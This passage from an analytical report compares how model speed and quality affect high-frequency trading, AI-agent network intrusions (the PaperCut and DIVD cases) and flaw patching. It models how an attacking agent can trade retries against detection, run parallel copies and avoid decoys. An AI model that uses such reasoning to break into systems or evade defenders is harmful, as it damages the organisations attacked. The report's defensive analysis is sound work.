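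Budish includes races to respond to public news, such as a company announcement or a Federal Reserve decision. A program can compare a new interest rate with the expected one almost instantly. An 80-page court judgment is harder to interpret, and the first traders to react may misread it, so a slower reader can still profit if the price has not fully adjusted.

In the London data, the winner's average gain on FTSE 100 shares was 1.01 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) one second after a race and 1.25 after 100 seconds, so most of the price movement took place within the first second. For the 250 next-largest companies, the gain grew from 1.78 basis points to 4.24 over the same period, so someone who bought one of these shares a second late could have captured about 2.5 basis points on average. That would not have covered the cost of trading, which averaged just over 3 basis points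 across the whole sample. But most of these races followed small events, and a major announcement can move prices for much longer.

How much a slow reader loses depends on how quickly the market absorbs the news. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the remaining price movement takes place every H seconds. A trader who acts after t seconds can then capture a share of

2^(−t/H)

of the movement. The table applies this to a stronger model that takes 10 seconds and a weaker one that takes 150, the 15-fold penalty estimated earlier.

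| Time for half the movement to take place | Left after 10 seconds | Left after 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 0.003% |
| 1 minute | 89% | 18% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 97% |
| 1 trading day of 8.5 hours | 99.98% | 99.7% |

Trading costs widen the relative difference in profit. If the full price movement is worth 30 basis points, half of the remaining movement happens each minute, and a trade costs 3 basis points, the stronger side makes about 24 basis points and the weaker side about 2. After 199 seconds, the trade is no longer profitable. Better analysis that found news worth 60 basis points instead of 30 would keep the trade profitable for only one more minute.

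A delay of 150 seconds costs almost nothing when a position is held for days. A weaker model then has time to finish its additional reasoning, and the outcome depends on whether this lets it predict prices better than the stronger model.

### Backtests and live trading

Researchers have built many language-model agents for this slower kind of trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and background works up to 30 September 2026. In 80 of them, a system issued orders or chose positions, and the researchers tested those decisions on historical, simulated or live markets. These systems typically gather news and prices, retrieve past experience, reason about what to do and place an order. TradingAgents, for example, divides this work among several agents with different roles. Each step adds delay, which matters little if the agent trades once a day.

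A backtest replays old prices and calculates what the agent would have earned. In a forward test, the agent trades with real or imaginary money and commits to each decision before anyone knows the next price. Backtests can be especially misleading for language models, because training text that runs to 2025 may include reports of which shares rose in 2024. Testing on a period after the data used to tune the agent doesn't solve this problem if the underlying model's training text covers that period.

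Xia and colleagues found that 50 of the 80 studies reported separating their data properly by date, 48 reported guarding against survivorship bias, and 47 reported explicit trading costs. Survivorship bias arises when a test includes only companies that are still in business. Leaving out trading costs can make a loss look like a profit. An agent that buys and sells its whole portfolio once a day, at 3 basis points a trade, pays about 15 per cent of the portfolio's value a year.

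The group of 80 mixes backtests with simulations and live trading, so its size does not indicate how many agents have made money with real orders. Live profits also take a long time to become convincing. If an agent's yearly return above a safe investment is R and the typical yearly variation in its returns is V, the strength of the evidence after T years is roughly

(R / V) · √T

Statisticians usually want this number to be at least 2. An agent with a ratio R/V of 1, which would be a good result for an investment fund, needs four years to reach 2, and would reach only 0.5 in a three-month trial. Agents that started trading in 2025 or 2026 are too new to have reached 2 unless their returns have been unusually good and steady, and developers often replace the underlying model within months. A firm that enters thousands of races a day finds out much sooner whether it is making money.

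### Rules that change the value of speed

Exchanges could also change the rules so that being first matters less. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and processes them together at a single price. Arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. Speed helps only when news comes so late in the interval that the faster firm can respond before it ends and the slower one cannot. With a lead of 79 microseconds and a 100-millisecond interval, that applies to less than 0.1 per cent of news.

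The auction also makes firms compete on price. In the earlier example, several firms notice that the share on offer at 501 pence is now worth 506. A firm that bids 502 loses to one that bids 504, and competition pushes the price close to 506. The owner of the stale offer then sells at nearly the right price, so market makers no longer need a wide spread to cover losses from sniping. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would lower investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

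Batch auctions would allow somewhat larger models but not long reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter model on an A100 takes 70 milliseconds per pass, so it could choose at most one word, such as "buy", in the interval between auctions. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and his co-authors add that trading programs would have a fixed period to process prices, and firms would have no reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed.

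An anonymous high-frequency trader quoted in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on high frequency trading* (2013) called batch auctions "far worse than the disease". The trader estimated that firms had recently spent $500 million on faster links between Chicago and New York and perhaps as much again within each market. The trader put the total at about $1 billion a year, which is small for markets of that size. This estimate covers only some of the spending on speed, and the later figure of $5 billion for the world's stock markets measures the profits at stake, not the spending. Both sides agree that the cost per trade is small. In London it was about £4 for every £100,000 traded, and Aquilina and colleagues write that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it.

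Exchanges and fast trading firms also have little reason to support batch auctions, because both would have to give up profits from the race for speed. Exchanges charge high fees for space near their own computers, and the firms keep much of what they win.

Some exchanges have instead introduced speed bumps, which briefly delay incoming messages. A symmetric bump delays everyone equally, so the order of arrival doesn't change. An asymmetric bump delays attempts to trade but lets market makers cancel immediately, which gives them time to withdraw stale offers. A delay of 200 microseconds would exceed the winning margin in about 90% of the London races. But it would help only market makers who try to cancel, and the average race included three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel.

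*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested symmetric and asymmetric speed bumps in a laboratory market, where participants could keep their money or spend it on faster trading. Without a speed bump, they spent 75 per cent of it on speed. Asymmetric bumps reduced that spending by 20 per cent, while symmetric ones had little effect. The experiment shows how the rules change incentives, but not how spreads respond on a real exchange, where market makers and investors can trade elsewhere.

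A badly designed speed bump can make the race worse. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha and the American exchange NYSE Arca chose asymmetric delays of random length. According to the same study, these delays could encourage firms to spend more on speed, and exchanges adopt speed bumps to attract business from competitors, so they design them to increase their own profits rather than to end the race.

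## Intrusion and response inside a computer network

Trading races end within microseconds, but an intrusion into a computer network can last minutes, hours or days, so a language model has time to reason while it is going on. The intruder first gains entry to one machine, then spreads to others, and finally steals data or does damage. The defender has to detect the intrusion, investigate it, decide what to do and contain it, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network:

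response time = detection + investigation + decision + containment

In this race, the intruder gains in stages. If the defender contains the first machine before the intruder moves to another, the loss is usually small. Each further machine the intruder reaches adds to the damage and the cleanup work. A late response is therefore still useful, unlike a late order on a stock exchange.

### How quickly intruders move

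Security companies measure the first part of the race by breakout time, the period between an intruder's initial access and its move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry. CrowdStrike sells defences against such attacks, so it gains when customers worry about speed. Its average also covers criminal groups whether or not they used AI.

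The Russian technology site iXBT gathered later reports about AI agents in *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* ("The speed of automated attacks is growing"). In one, a decoy system on Amazon's AWS cloud recorded an agent carrying out a complete attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The decoy logged 94 events, about one every eight seconds, and the agent made no syntax errors. Decoys are meant to attract intruders, so this time probably shows how quickly an agent works when nobody tries to stop it.

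Two cases on real systems were about as fast. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) describes an incident in which attackers using AI went from stolen login details to full control of a company's cloud account. In an incident Microsoft published in November, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed passwords to extracting secrets from a cloud service. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* warns that this is one observed case and doesn't show how quickly such intrusions normally succeed. It also mentions an AI-assisted campaign against East Asian universities in which some long attempts failed.

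Other intrusions took much longer. A manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*, described an attacker whose agents exploited 50 weaknesses and attack paths in one organisation within 10 hours. He estimated that people would have needed a couple of weeks. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a four-day operation in which agents took over 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. These agents were not necessarily working more slowly than those in the five-minute case, which involved only one set of secrets. Security companies also have more reason to publicise their fastest cases than their typical ones.

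David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said on CNN that more than 30 types of agent had broken into a customer's systems, stolen data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. He said the customer noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began to fail. According to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, Kennedy did not name the company, and nobody has independently confirmed his account.

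### How much reasoning fits between commands

According to iXBT, CrowdStrike estimates that an AI agent can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person usually manages a few dozen. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on adversaries, told SiliconANGLE that one observed agent issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. Both figures come from CrowdStrike, so neither independently confirms the other.

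At 1,500 commands an hour, an agent issues one every 2.4 seconds. A model writing 80 tokens a second produces fewer than 200 tokens in that time, even if the commands run instantly. The agents therefore cannot reason at length before each command, unless several of them work in parallel or one answer contains a batch of commands. In a campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, one agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. After the defences blocked the first attempt, an agent changed its approach within 29 seconds, which is long enough to write about 2,300 tokens, or a short plan. It obtained login data from a central server 17 minutes later.

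If the earlier estimate of a 15-fold delay applied to each command, a weaker model would issue one every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, and would take about 3 hours and 10 minutes to attack the AWS decoy. These times probably overstate the delay, because the commands themselves wouldn't run more slowly. Even so, 100 commands an hour is more than a person usually issues, so the weaker model would be slow compared with another AI system but still faster than a human intruder.

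The fastest breakout in CrowdStrike's data took 27 seconds, which is too short for a person to read an alert and act on it but plenty of time for a program. George Kurtz, the company's head, told a conference in September that "when attacker has inference speed, there is no breakout time", but this is not literally true, because inference and the attacker's commands both take time.

### How long defenders take

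Security teams commonly aim to detect a threat within 1 minute, investigate it within 10 and deal with it within 60, a target known as the 1-10-60 rule. If these stages happen in sequence, they can take up to 71 minutes, more than twice the average breakout time in 2025.

An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) shows how much longer a response can take. DIVD's mostly volunteer researchers look for software flaws and warn the people affected. On 21 September 2026 intruders used two previously unknown flaws to enter its helpdesk system. According to DIVD's statements in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), an AI agent helped them gain full control of that system within seconds and then chose each further step by itself. DIVD needed 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare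 a first response and 9 more hours to contain it, iXBT reports. The institute's response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case as opened on 22 September but gives no response times, so the three figures come from a secondary report.

The stages add up to 28 hours and 19 minutes. Detection accounts for about 1 per cent of that, so instant detection alone would have saved DIVD almost no time. During those 28 hours, an agent at full speed could have issued about 42,000 commands, and the hypothetical weaker agent about 2,800. The damage was smaller than one would expect from these numbers because DIVD had divided its network into segments, which kept the intruders out of other parts, and because its staff acted after detection. A volunteer organisation is likely to respond more slowly than a bank with staff on duty all night.

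A simple model shows when the intruder's speed matters. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to spread in any given minute and takes B minutes on average. If the defender contains the first machine t minutes after entry, the probability that the intruder has already spread is

1 − e^(−t/B)

The table compares two intruders. The first uses a strong model, and its B is 29 minutes. The second uses a weaker model that takes 15 times as long, or 7 hours and 15 minutes. These figures are illustrative, since real breakout times may follow a different pattern.

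| Defender contains the first machine after | Strong model has spread | Weaker model has spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 7% | 0.5% |
| 71 minutes | 91% | 15% |
| 28 hours 19 minutes | almost 100% | 98% |

The weaker model's delay hurts the intruder most against the defender who needs 71 minutes. Both intruders nearly always have enough time against a defender as slow as DIVD, and both usually fail against one that acts within two minutes. Kennedy's account, if true, describes a slow defender. An attack 15 times slower than the one he described would have taken three and a half hours, and the company would still have noticed it an hour too late.

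### More attempts against a better model

A weaker model needs to succeed at each stage of an intrusion as well as have enough time. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested 10 leading AI models on a simulated intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. All 10 broke into the test system, which Ensign called a trivial task, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. A better model therefore helps most after entry. The newspaper doesn't report how many tokens the models could use or whether anybody was defending the system, so it is unclear whether the weaker models would have caught up with more computation.

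In mathematics, a model can make a hundred wrong attempts at no cost beyond the computation. In a network with active defenders, each failed attempt may raise an alarm. Suppose an intrusion has n steps, an attempt at any step succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices a failed attempt with probability d. If the intruder keeps trying, the probability that it finishes without the defender noticing a failure is

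( p / (p + (1 − p)·d) )^n

If an intrusion takes ten steps and the defender notices one failed attempt in 20, a strong model that succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts needs about 11 attempts on average and finishes unnoticed in 95 per cent of cases. A weaker model that succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts needs about 33 and finishes unnoticed in only 33 per cent of cases. Making three times as many attempts would take only modest extra computation, but each additional failure gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

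If the defender notices only one failure in 200, the weaker model finishes unnoticed in 89 per cent of cases and the strong one in 99 per cent. More attempts can therefore largely make up for a weaker model, but only when the defender rarely notices failures.

The intruder could instead use its computation to reason longer before each command. This makes no noise on the network and may raise p, but it gives the defender more time to discover the original entry. A weaker model therefore has to choose between making more noise and taking more time. DIVD called the attack by the agent in its network "loud and very very messy" and said that the agent had interfered with its own work. The agent also wrote detailed comments on what it was doing, which made the attack easier for DIVD's staff to reconstruct.

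PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* likewise mentions telltale bursts of activity in AI-run attacks. CrowdStrike's (2026) threat-hunting report found that signs of intrusion triggered by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. This may be because agents are easier to notice, or because there are more of them.

Rehearsing an attack would let the intruder make mistakes where the defender can't see them, but the intruder would need a copy of the network to practise on. Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3, points out that AI models learn from public data on security and not from an organisation's internal records, such as how its network is arranged. The defender has those records and can prepare without time pressure. Horizon3 sells a system that safely attacks its customers' networks so that they can repair weaknesses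 before an intruder finds them.

### Isolating a machine before analysing it

The defender can act before it finishes its analysis. It can isolate a suspicious machine or suspend an account within seconds, then investigate and restore access if the alarm was false. The intruder can no longer use an isolated machine to spread, so the defender can continue reasoning about that machine under almost no time pressure.

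Blackpoint Cyber sells an automated response service for Microsoft and Google work accounts, which it claims contains attacks in less than two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. These are the seller's own figures and cover only identity-based attacks. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026) adds that the system acts by itself only on threats it rates with high confidence. At its fastest, the system would be just quick enough to stop a 27-second breakout. At its average speed, it might be far too late for that breakout but would be in time for most intrusions that take half an hour.

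False alarms are the reason for the restriction to high-confidence cases. Let p now be the probability that an alarm is real, ℓ the average loss for each minute an intruder remains free, and c the cost for each minute a healthy machine is offline. If the analysis takes a minutes, isolating the machine first is the better choice when

p·ℓ·a > (1 − p)·c·a

The analysis time a appears on both sides and cancels, so the defender should isolate the machine whenever

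p > c / (c + ℓ)

Suppose an intruder left free costs £1,000 a minute. For a laptop that costs £1 a minute when it is offline, the defender should isolate first if the chance that the alarm is real is at least 0.1 per cent. For a hospital's records server, which costs £5,000 a minute offline, the chance has to be above 83 per cent. The rule leaves out any fixed cost of disconnecting a machine, such as lost work, which would raise both thresholds.

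The speed of the analysis doesn't affect this choice, but it does affect how much a wrong choice costs. Suppose the defender's stronger model takes 10 seconds to recognise a false alarm and a weaker one takes 150. Isolating the laptop over a false alarm then costs about 17 pence with the stronger model and £2.50 with the weaker one, a difference that hardly matters. Isolating the hospital server by mistake costs about £830 with the stronger model and £12,500 with the weaker. If the defender leaves the server connected during the analysis and the intrusion is real, the losses are about £170 with the stronger model and £2,500 with the weaker. A weaker model with more computation is therefore adequate for machines that the defender can cheaply isolate, but poorly suited to those that have to stay connected.

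Most alarms are false. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) describes a trial by another vendor, Stellar Cyber, of software that sorts alerts. The software closed 8,047 alerts as confident false positives, or 64 per cent of its verdicts, and passed 1,875, about 15 per cent, to people as real threats. A 15 per cent chance of a real threat would justify isolating the laptop in the example, but not the server.

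The trial lasted 124 days, so the software closed about 65 false alarms a day across all the customers. If each had taken one machine offline for ten minutes, the customers would have lost nearly 11 machine-hours a day. An analysis of 150 seconds would reduce the loss to under 3 hours, and one of 10 seconds to about 11 minutes. An intruder can also exploit automatic isolation by provoking false alarms so that the defence takes healthy machines offline.

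### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or machine that looks valuable but has no real use. Legitimate users have little reason to touch one, so an alarm from it is much more likely to be genuine than an ordinary alert. Decoys therefore work well with automatic isolation, because the defender can reach even a high confidence threshold without a long analysis.

AI models seem to be easier to deceive than people. In research that Horizon3 published in June 2026, 21 models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers. Some leading models fell for them more than 90 per cent of the time, so stronger models aren't necessarily better at spotting decoys. Horizon3 sells security products, and its chief executive promotes deception as a cheap and effective defence, but he concedes that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy and that organisations need other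 controls as well.

Decoys are a particular problem for an intruder that runs parallel copies, because a single copy's failure can alert the defender to all of them, whereas parallel scaling normally needs only one copy to succeed. If each of five copies meets a decoy and has a 21.5 per cent chance of avoiding it, the chance that all five do so is about one in 2,000, provided that they choose independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so the true chance is probably higher, though it cannot exceed 21.5 per cent if all the copies are typical of the models tested.

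A decoy also uses up the intruder's time. The agent that attacked the AWS decoy spent nearly 13 minutes there, and an agent 15 times slower would have wasted over three hours. The defender benefits only if it uses that time, so an alert within a minute is little help to an organisation that then needs 28 hours to contain the attack.

### Waiting for a person

Much of the defender's delay arises outside the model. Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to see a recommendation, understand it and approve isolating a machine. The whole response then takes 30 minutes and 10 seconds if the model's analysis takes 10 seconds, and 32 minutes and 30 seconds if it takes 150 seconds. A model 15 times faster therefore shortens the response by only 7 per cent. If the defender removes the approval step, the faster model makes the response 15 times faster, not counting the time needed to isolate the machine.

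Attackers have already removed some human delays from their operations. Criminal groups often sell network access to other groups, and the median time for this handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to iXBT. Defenders have found it harder to remove such delays. Philippa Cogswell of Palo Alto Networks told The Straits Times that security staff suffer from "decision paralysis" when they must make critical choices quickly with incomplete evidence.

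Stellar Cyber keeps a human review step even though people and its software reached the same verdict 99.7 per cent of the time. A spokeswoman argued that one missed threat could grow into a disaster. At that rate of agreement, a reviewer disagrees with about 3 verdicts in 1,000 but could delay all 1,000. The agreement is weaker evidence of the software's accuracy if the reviewers saw its verdict before forming their own. When the defender can undo an action within minutes, it makes more sense to let the software act and have a person check afterwards. Wiping a machine or shutting down a hospital server is harder to reverse, so the 30-minute wait may be justified in those cases.

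An organisation can reduce the wait by deciding in advance which accounts and machines the software may isolate without approval. At Blackpoint, human analysts set those limits. The organisation must also be able to carry out the decision quickly. In a survey of 89 organisations that use or test AI agents, those that gave each agent its own digital identity were almost twice as likely to say they could withdraw its access within minutes. Where several agents share credentials, cutting one off may also disconnect the others and the staff who use them.

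Eurasia Review's article recommends removing the decision from the response. A system that guards the data itself can refuse every request outside a user's assigned work, before anyone has recognised an attack. Like the circuits in high-frequency trading, such a rule takes almost no time to apply, because people have already decided what to refuse. The rule works less well when an intruder uses a valid account to do what its owner normally does. CrowdStrike found that 82 per cent of the intrusions it detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, because attackers used valid login details and approved connections. A defender then has to recognise unusual behaviour, and analysing it takes time.

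## Finding, patching and exploiting software flaws

An intruder without a valid login can often get in through a flaw in the victim's software. Flaws accounted for 31 per cent of known entry routes in the breaches that Verizon, an American telecoms company, studied for its 2026 report. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), flaws overtook stolen login details for the first time. The contest over a flaw starts well before any break-in. Attackers try to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, while the software's maker tries to find it first and publish a patch, which every owner then has to install. These steps take hours, weeks or months, so a slow model has far more time than during most intrusions.

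### Searching code with many copies

Many copies of a model can split the work of examining a large program. Suppose the program has 1,000 parts and a copy needs 60,000 tokens of reasoning to examine each part. At 80 tokens a second each, one copy would take nearly nine days, while 1,000 copies would finish in 12.5 minutes. The output tokens would cost $2,400 either way at the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

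By the rough estimate used earlier, a weaker model needs about 27 times as many tokens. If it can use them for 27 separate attempts at each part, and its owner has enough chips, the search still takes 12.5 minutes and costs at most about $65,000. If it needs longer chains of reasoning instead, the search takes about 15 times as long, or just over three hours. That delay would be far too long in a trading race, but it hardly matters when software owners take weeks to install a patch.

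Some flaws arise only from interactions between two distant parts of a program, and copies that each read one part would miss them. The 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs, and examining them all at the same rate would cost about $1.2 million. A stronger model that could pick out the pairs worth examining would avoid most of that expense, so model quality still matters even when a search is easy to split among copies.

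The search for flaws also benefits from automatic testing. A program can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to trigger it on a test machine, so it can pick out one good attempt from many bad ones, as Lean does with proofs. Unlike an intruder inside a network, an attacker looking for flaws can usually practise on a private copy of the software.

Microsoft's MDASH system combines parallel search with this kind of checking. According to the newsletter *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, it runs more than 100 specialised agents that look for flaws, debate the candidates and try to prove that the remaining ones are exploitable. It helped researchers find 16 new flaws, four of them critical, in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. The agents use both leading models and smaller distilled ones. The newsletter doesn't give the cost or duration of the search, so it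 is unclear how much money or time the smaller models saved.

Testing a repair is harder than testing an exploit. A program can confirm that the flaw no longer works and that the software still passes its existing tests, but those tests cover only the problems somebody anticipated. An exploit that fails on half its targets is still useful to an attacker, but a software maker would have to withdraw a patch that disabled one machine in a thousand. The defender therefore has to do more checking after its model produces a patch.

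Software maintainers also have to deal with everything the searches find. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of programmes run by cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and HackerOne, a company that handles reports of flaws, to a backlog of reports. A report with a working demonstration saves maintainers some effort, but someone still has to repair the software and release the new version.

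### The PaperCut campaign

An attack on users of PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices, shows how quickly agents can turn a known flaw into break-ins. The security company GreyNoise, which runs sensors across the internet to attract attackers, reconstructed the campaign in *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF*. The times below are in UTC.

| Time in 2026 | Event | Time since work began |
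|---|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes a security warning | |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts work | 0 |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia | 3 h 55 min |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network | 6 h 15 min |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins | 17 h 45 min |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 installations compromised | 32 h 27 min |
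| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, at least 440 installations compromised | 49 h |

The installations belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and to some victims GreyNoise could not name. When the mass campaign started, the attacker got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. Hundreds of agents were working at once, so these figures measure throughput rather than the time a single agent took to break into an organisation.

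The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models. Such open models trail closed ones by seven months in orchestrating attacks, according to Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). The attacker was therefore probably using a model some way behind the best and running many copies to compensate.

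An even slower model would have changed little. If the work before the first break-in had taken 15 times as long, the break-in would have happened early on 3 September, still within a week of PaperCut's warning. A model 15 times slower would have caused less delay than that, because part of the four hours was spent downloading software, running tests and waiting for a person. At 16:04, for example, the agents asked for permission to continue, and the next recorded step came almost five minutes later.

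The attacker's own pauses were much longer than that, and a faster model would not have shortened them. Four days passed between the warning and the start of work, about 25 times as long as the work took. GreyNoise then lists no activity for ten hours after the attacker gained full control of the first network. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian, and in Moscow those ten hours ran from midnight to ten in the morning, so the attacker may have been asleep.

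Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on files the attacker left exposed, describes repeated waves of the same campaign, in which the agents analysed failures, changed their code and tried again. More computation helped with this, but while the agents collected login details from 280 of the 440 installations, they gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. A firewall stopped them in at least one case.

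PaperCut's customers were also at risk before this attacker began. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) notes that PaperCut's warning of 27 August already mentioned active attacks. The earliest victims were not racing to install a patch, because they didn't know they needed one.

Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* points out that one campaign cannot establish how fast such attacks usually are. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes another case in which an agent surveyed ten product families and concentrated on seven flaws, but the campaign had little effect. Microsoft reports that people still choose the targets and make the operational decisions in most of the campaigns it observes.

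### Measuring the time to exploit and the time to repair

Published figures for the speed of exploitation and repair differ widely because they measure different intervals. Microsoft's report gives a median time from discovery to "weaponization", meaning a working exploit. TechTarget's *News brief* gives an average from the security company Flashpoint. For repair, CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* quotes Verizon's median for more than 13,000 organisations, and Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives another median from Qualys, which supplied Verizon with repair records.

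| Figure from | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Somebody discovers the flaw "in the wild" | An exploit is ready | Median well below 24 hours |
| Flashpoint | The flaw becomes public | Attackers use it | Average of 44 days in 2025 |
| Qualys | The owner's scan detects the flaw | The flaw is closed | Median of 9 days |
| Verizon | An organisation detects the flaw | The organisation has fully patched it | Median of 43 days |

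Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine 3rd in world for recorded cyberattacks* (2026) indicates that Microsoft measures time from when a flaw is first spotted in real attacks. If so, the figure covers only flaws that had already attracted attackers, and is little guide to those that researchers report privately to the maker. It also does not apply to every flaw. Microsoft expects about 72,000 flaws to be published worldwide in 2026, while as of February the American cybersecurity agency CISA had just over 1,500 on its entire list of flaws known to have been exploited.

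Flashpoint's average fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days, so it also shows exploitation speeding up. An average of 44 days is compatible with a median below one day because a few old flaws can greatly raise the average. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws after one day each and a tenth flaw after 431 days, the average is 44 days and the median is one day.

The gap between 9 and 43 days on the defending side may have a similar explanation. A flaw usually affects several machines, and an organisation has fully patched it only when the last one is done. If each machine independently has an even chance of being repaired within every nine days, the probability that all n machines are repaired after t days is

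(1 − 2^(−t/9))^n

With 19 machines, this reaches one half at about 43 days. In practice, more flaws stay open for a long time than this simple model predicts. Qualys found that 35 per cent of known-exploited flaws on individual machines were still open four weeks after CISA listed them, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. It also found that about 9 per cent remained open in the long run.

Verizon's median of 43 days is probably optimistic. Organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, so a median that included unfinished repairs would almost certainly be longer. Verizon's figure also comes from a period ending in October 2025, while Microsoft's covers the year to June 2026. For both reasons, subtracting one figure from the other would not show how long a typical owner is exposed.

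CISA added the PaperCut flaws to its list on 31 August, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Exploitation of PaperCut Vulnerabilities Compromises 440 Servers Globally*, and GreyNoise recorded the last break-in on 2 September. Qualys takes its first weekly reading seven days after a listing, which in this case would have come five days after the last recorded break-in.

### Where the defender's time goes

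By the time Verizon starts counting, the software maker has often already written the patch. The owner still has to identify the affected machines, decide how urgent the patch is, test it, wait for a suitable time to install it and check that it worked. InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) ("AI speeds up cyberattacks and increases pressure on businesses") likewise reports that repairs depend on testing, coordination and careful changes to complex systems.

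Faster reasoning saves little of these 43 days. Suppose a stronger model can work out in one hour how a patch will affect an organisation, and a weaker one needs 15 hours. The 14-hour difference is 1.4 per cent of the total. If the organisation installs patches only in a monthly maintenance window, it waits 15 days on average for the next one, whichever model did the analysis. The slower model makes it miss a window only if one falls within those 14 hours, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

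Organizations often have good reason to delay a patch. An urgent patch can interrupt a factory or a water system, and Eurasia Review's article treats this as a serious objection to patching faster. Hospitals, ports and small utilities also have different staffing, contracts and safety duties, so they cannot all follow one timetable. Of the 440 PaperCut installations, 204 were in education, and many schools have few technical staff.

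Each of the 395 organisations had to decide for itself, because the affected PaperCut products run on the customer's own machines. PaperCut also sells a cloud version. A company that runs the software for all its customers can repair a flaw for everyone with one decision, so a model that writes and tests the patch sooner protects them sooner.

Owners also have more flaws to repair. The median organisation in Verizon's data faced 16 flaws from CISA's list in 2025, up from 11, while the share that organisations fully repaired fell from 38 to 26 per cent. Multiplying the number of flaws by the share repaired gives about four complete repairs in both years. Medians and overall shares don't strictly combine this way, but the result fits Qualys's finding that owners were closing more flaws than ever on individual machines and still falling behind. The number of these flaws still open after four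 weeks grew from 31 million to 184 million in four years.

Verizon suggested that the data may show a limit, a "speed of light", on how fast repairs can happen when they depend on people's judgement, approvals and maintenance windows. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap, though Qualys sells products for this purpose. Automation would let owners use a faster model's answer immediately, but it would remove the pause in which somebody might notice that a patch had broken something.

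An owner can often reduce the danger before installing a patch, for example by taking the affected program off the public internet or filtering requests to it. Microsoft (2026) recommends that companies report how quickly they reduce their exposure instead of counting installed patches. Eurasia Review's article suggests agreeing in advance on who can order such restrictions and which services must stay available. In the PaperCut case, an owner who spent a day discussing what to do after the warning would still have had three days before this attacker started.

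### A head start with the stronger model

A defender gains time if it can use a stronger model before attackers have a comparable one. Microsoft already searches Windows code with MDASH and leading models from other companies, according to its *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026). If open models are seven months behind the leading ones, a software maker with early access to a new model has about 210 days to find and repair flaws that attackers' models cannot yet find.

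Suppose the maker finds a flaw seven months before attackers would, publishes a patch on day 30, and the typical owner finishes installing it 43 days later. The owner is safe by day 73, more than four months before attackers would have found the flaw. But the patch reveals what the maker changed, which helps attackers find the flaw, so the maker's lead shrinks to 30 days for anyone who has not installed the patch. IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* ("Unpatched vulnerabilities") reports that AI is making it quicker to turn a patch into an exploit. In the article, Microsoft's security testers argue that a patch's availability matters less than how quickly it reaches every system.

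The seven-month lead is also uncertain. It is based on how well models orchestrate attacks, which may differ from how well they find flaws. An attacker with many chips can shorten the lead by running an older model for longer, since victims don't know the search is under way. Criminals may also get access to the leading closed models despite their makers' restrictions.

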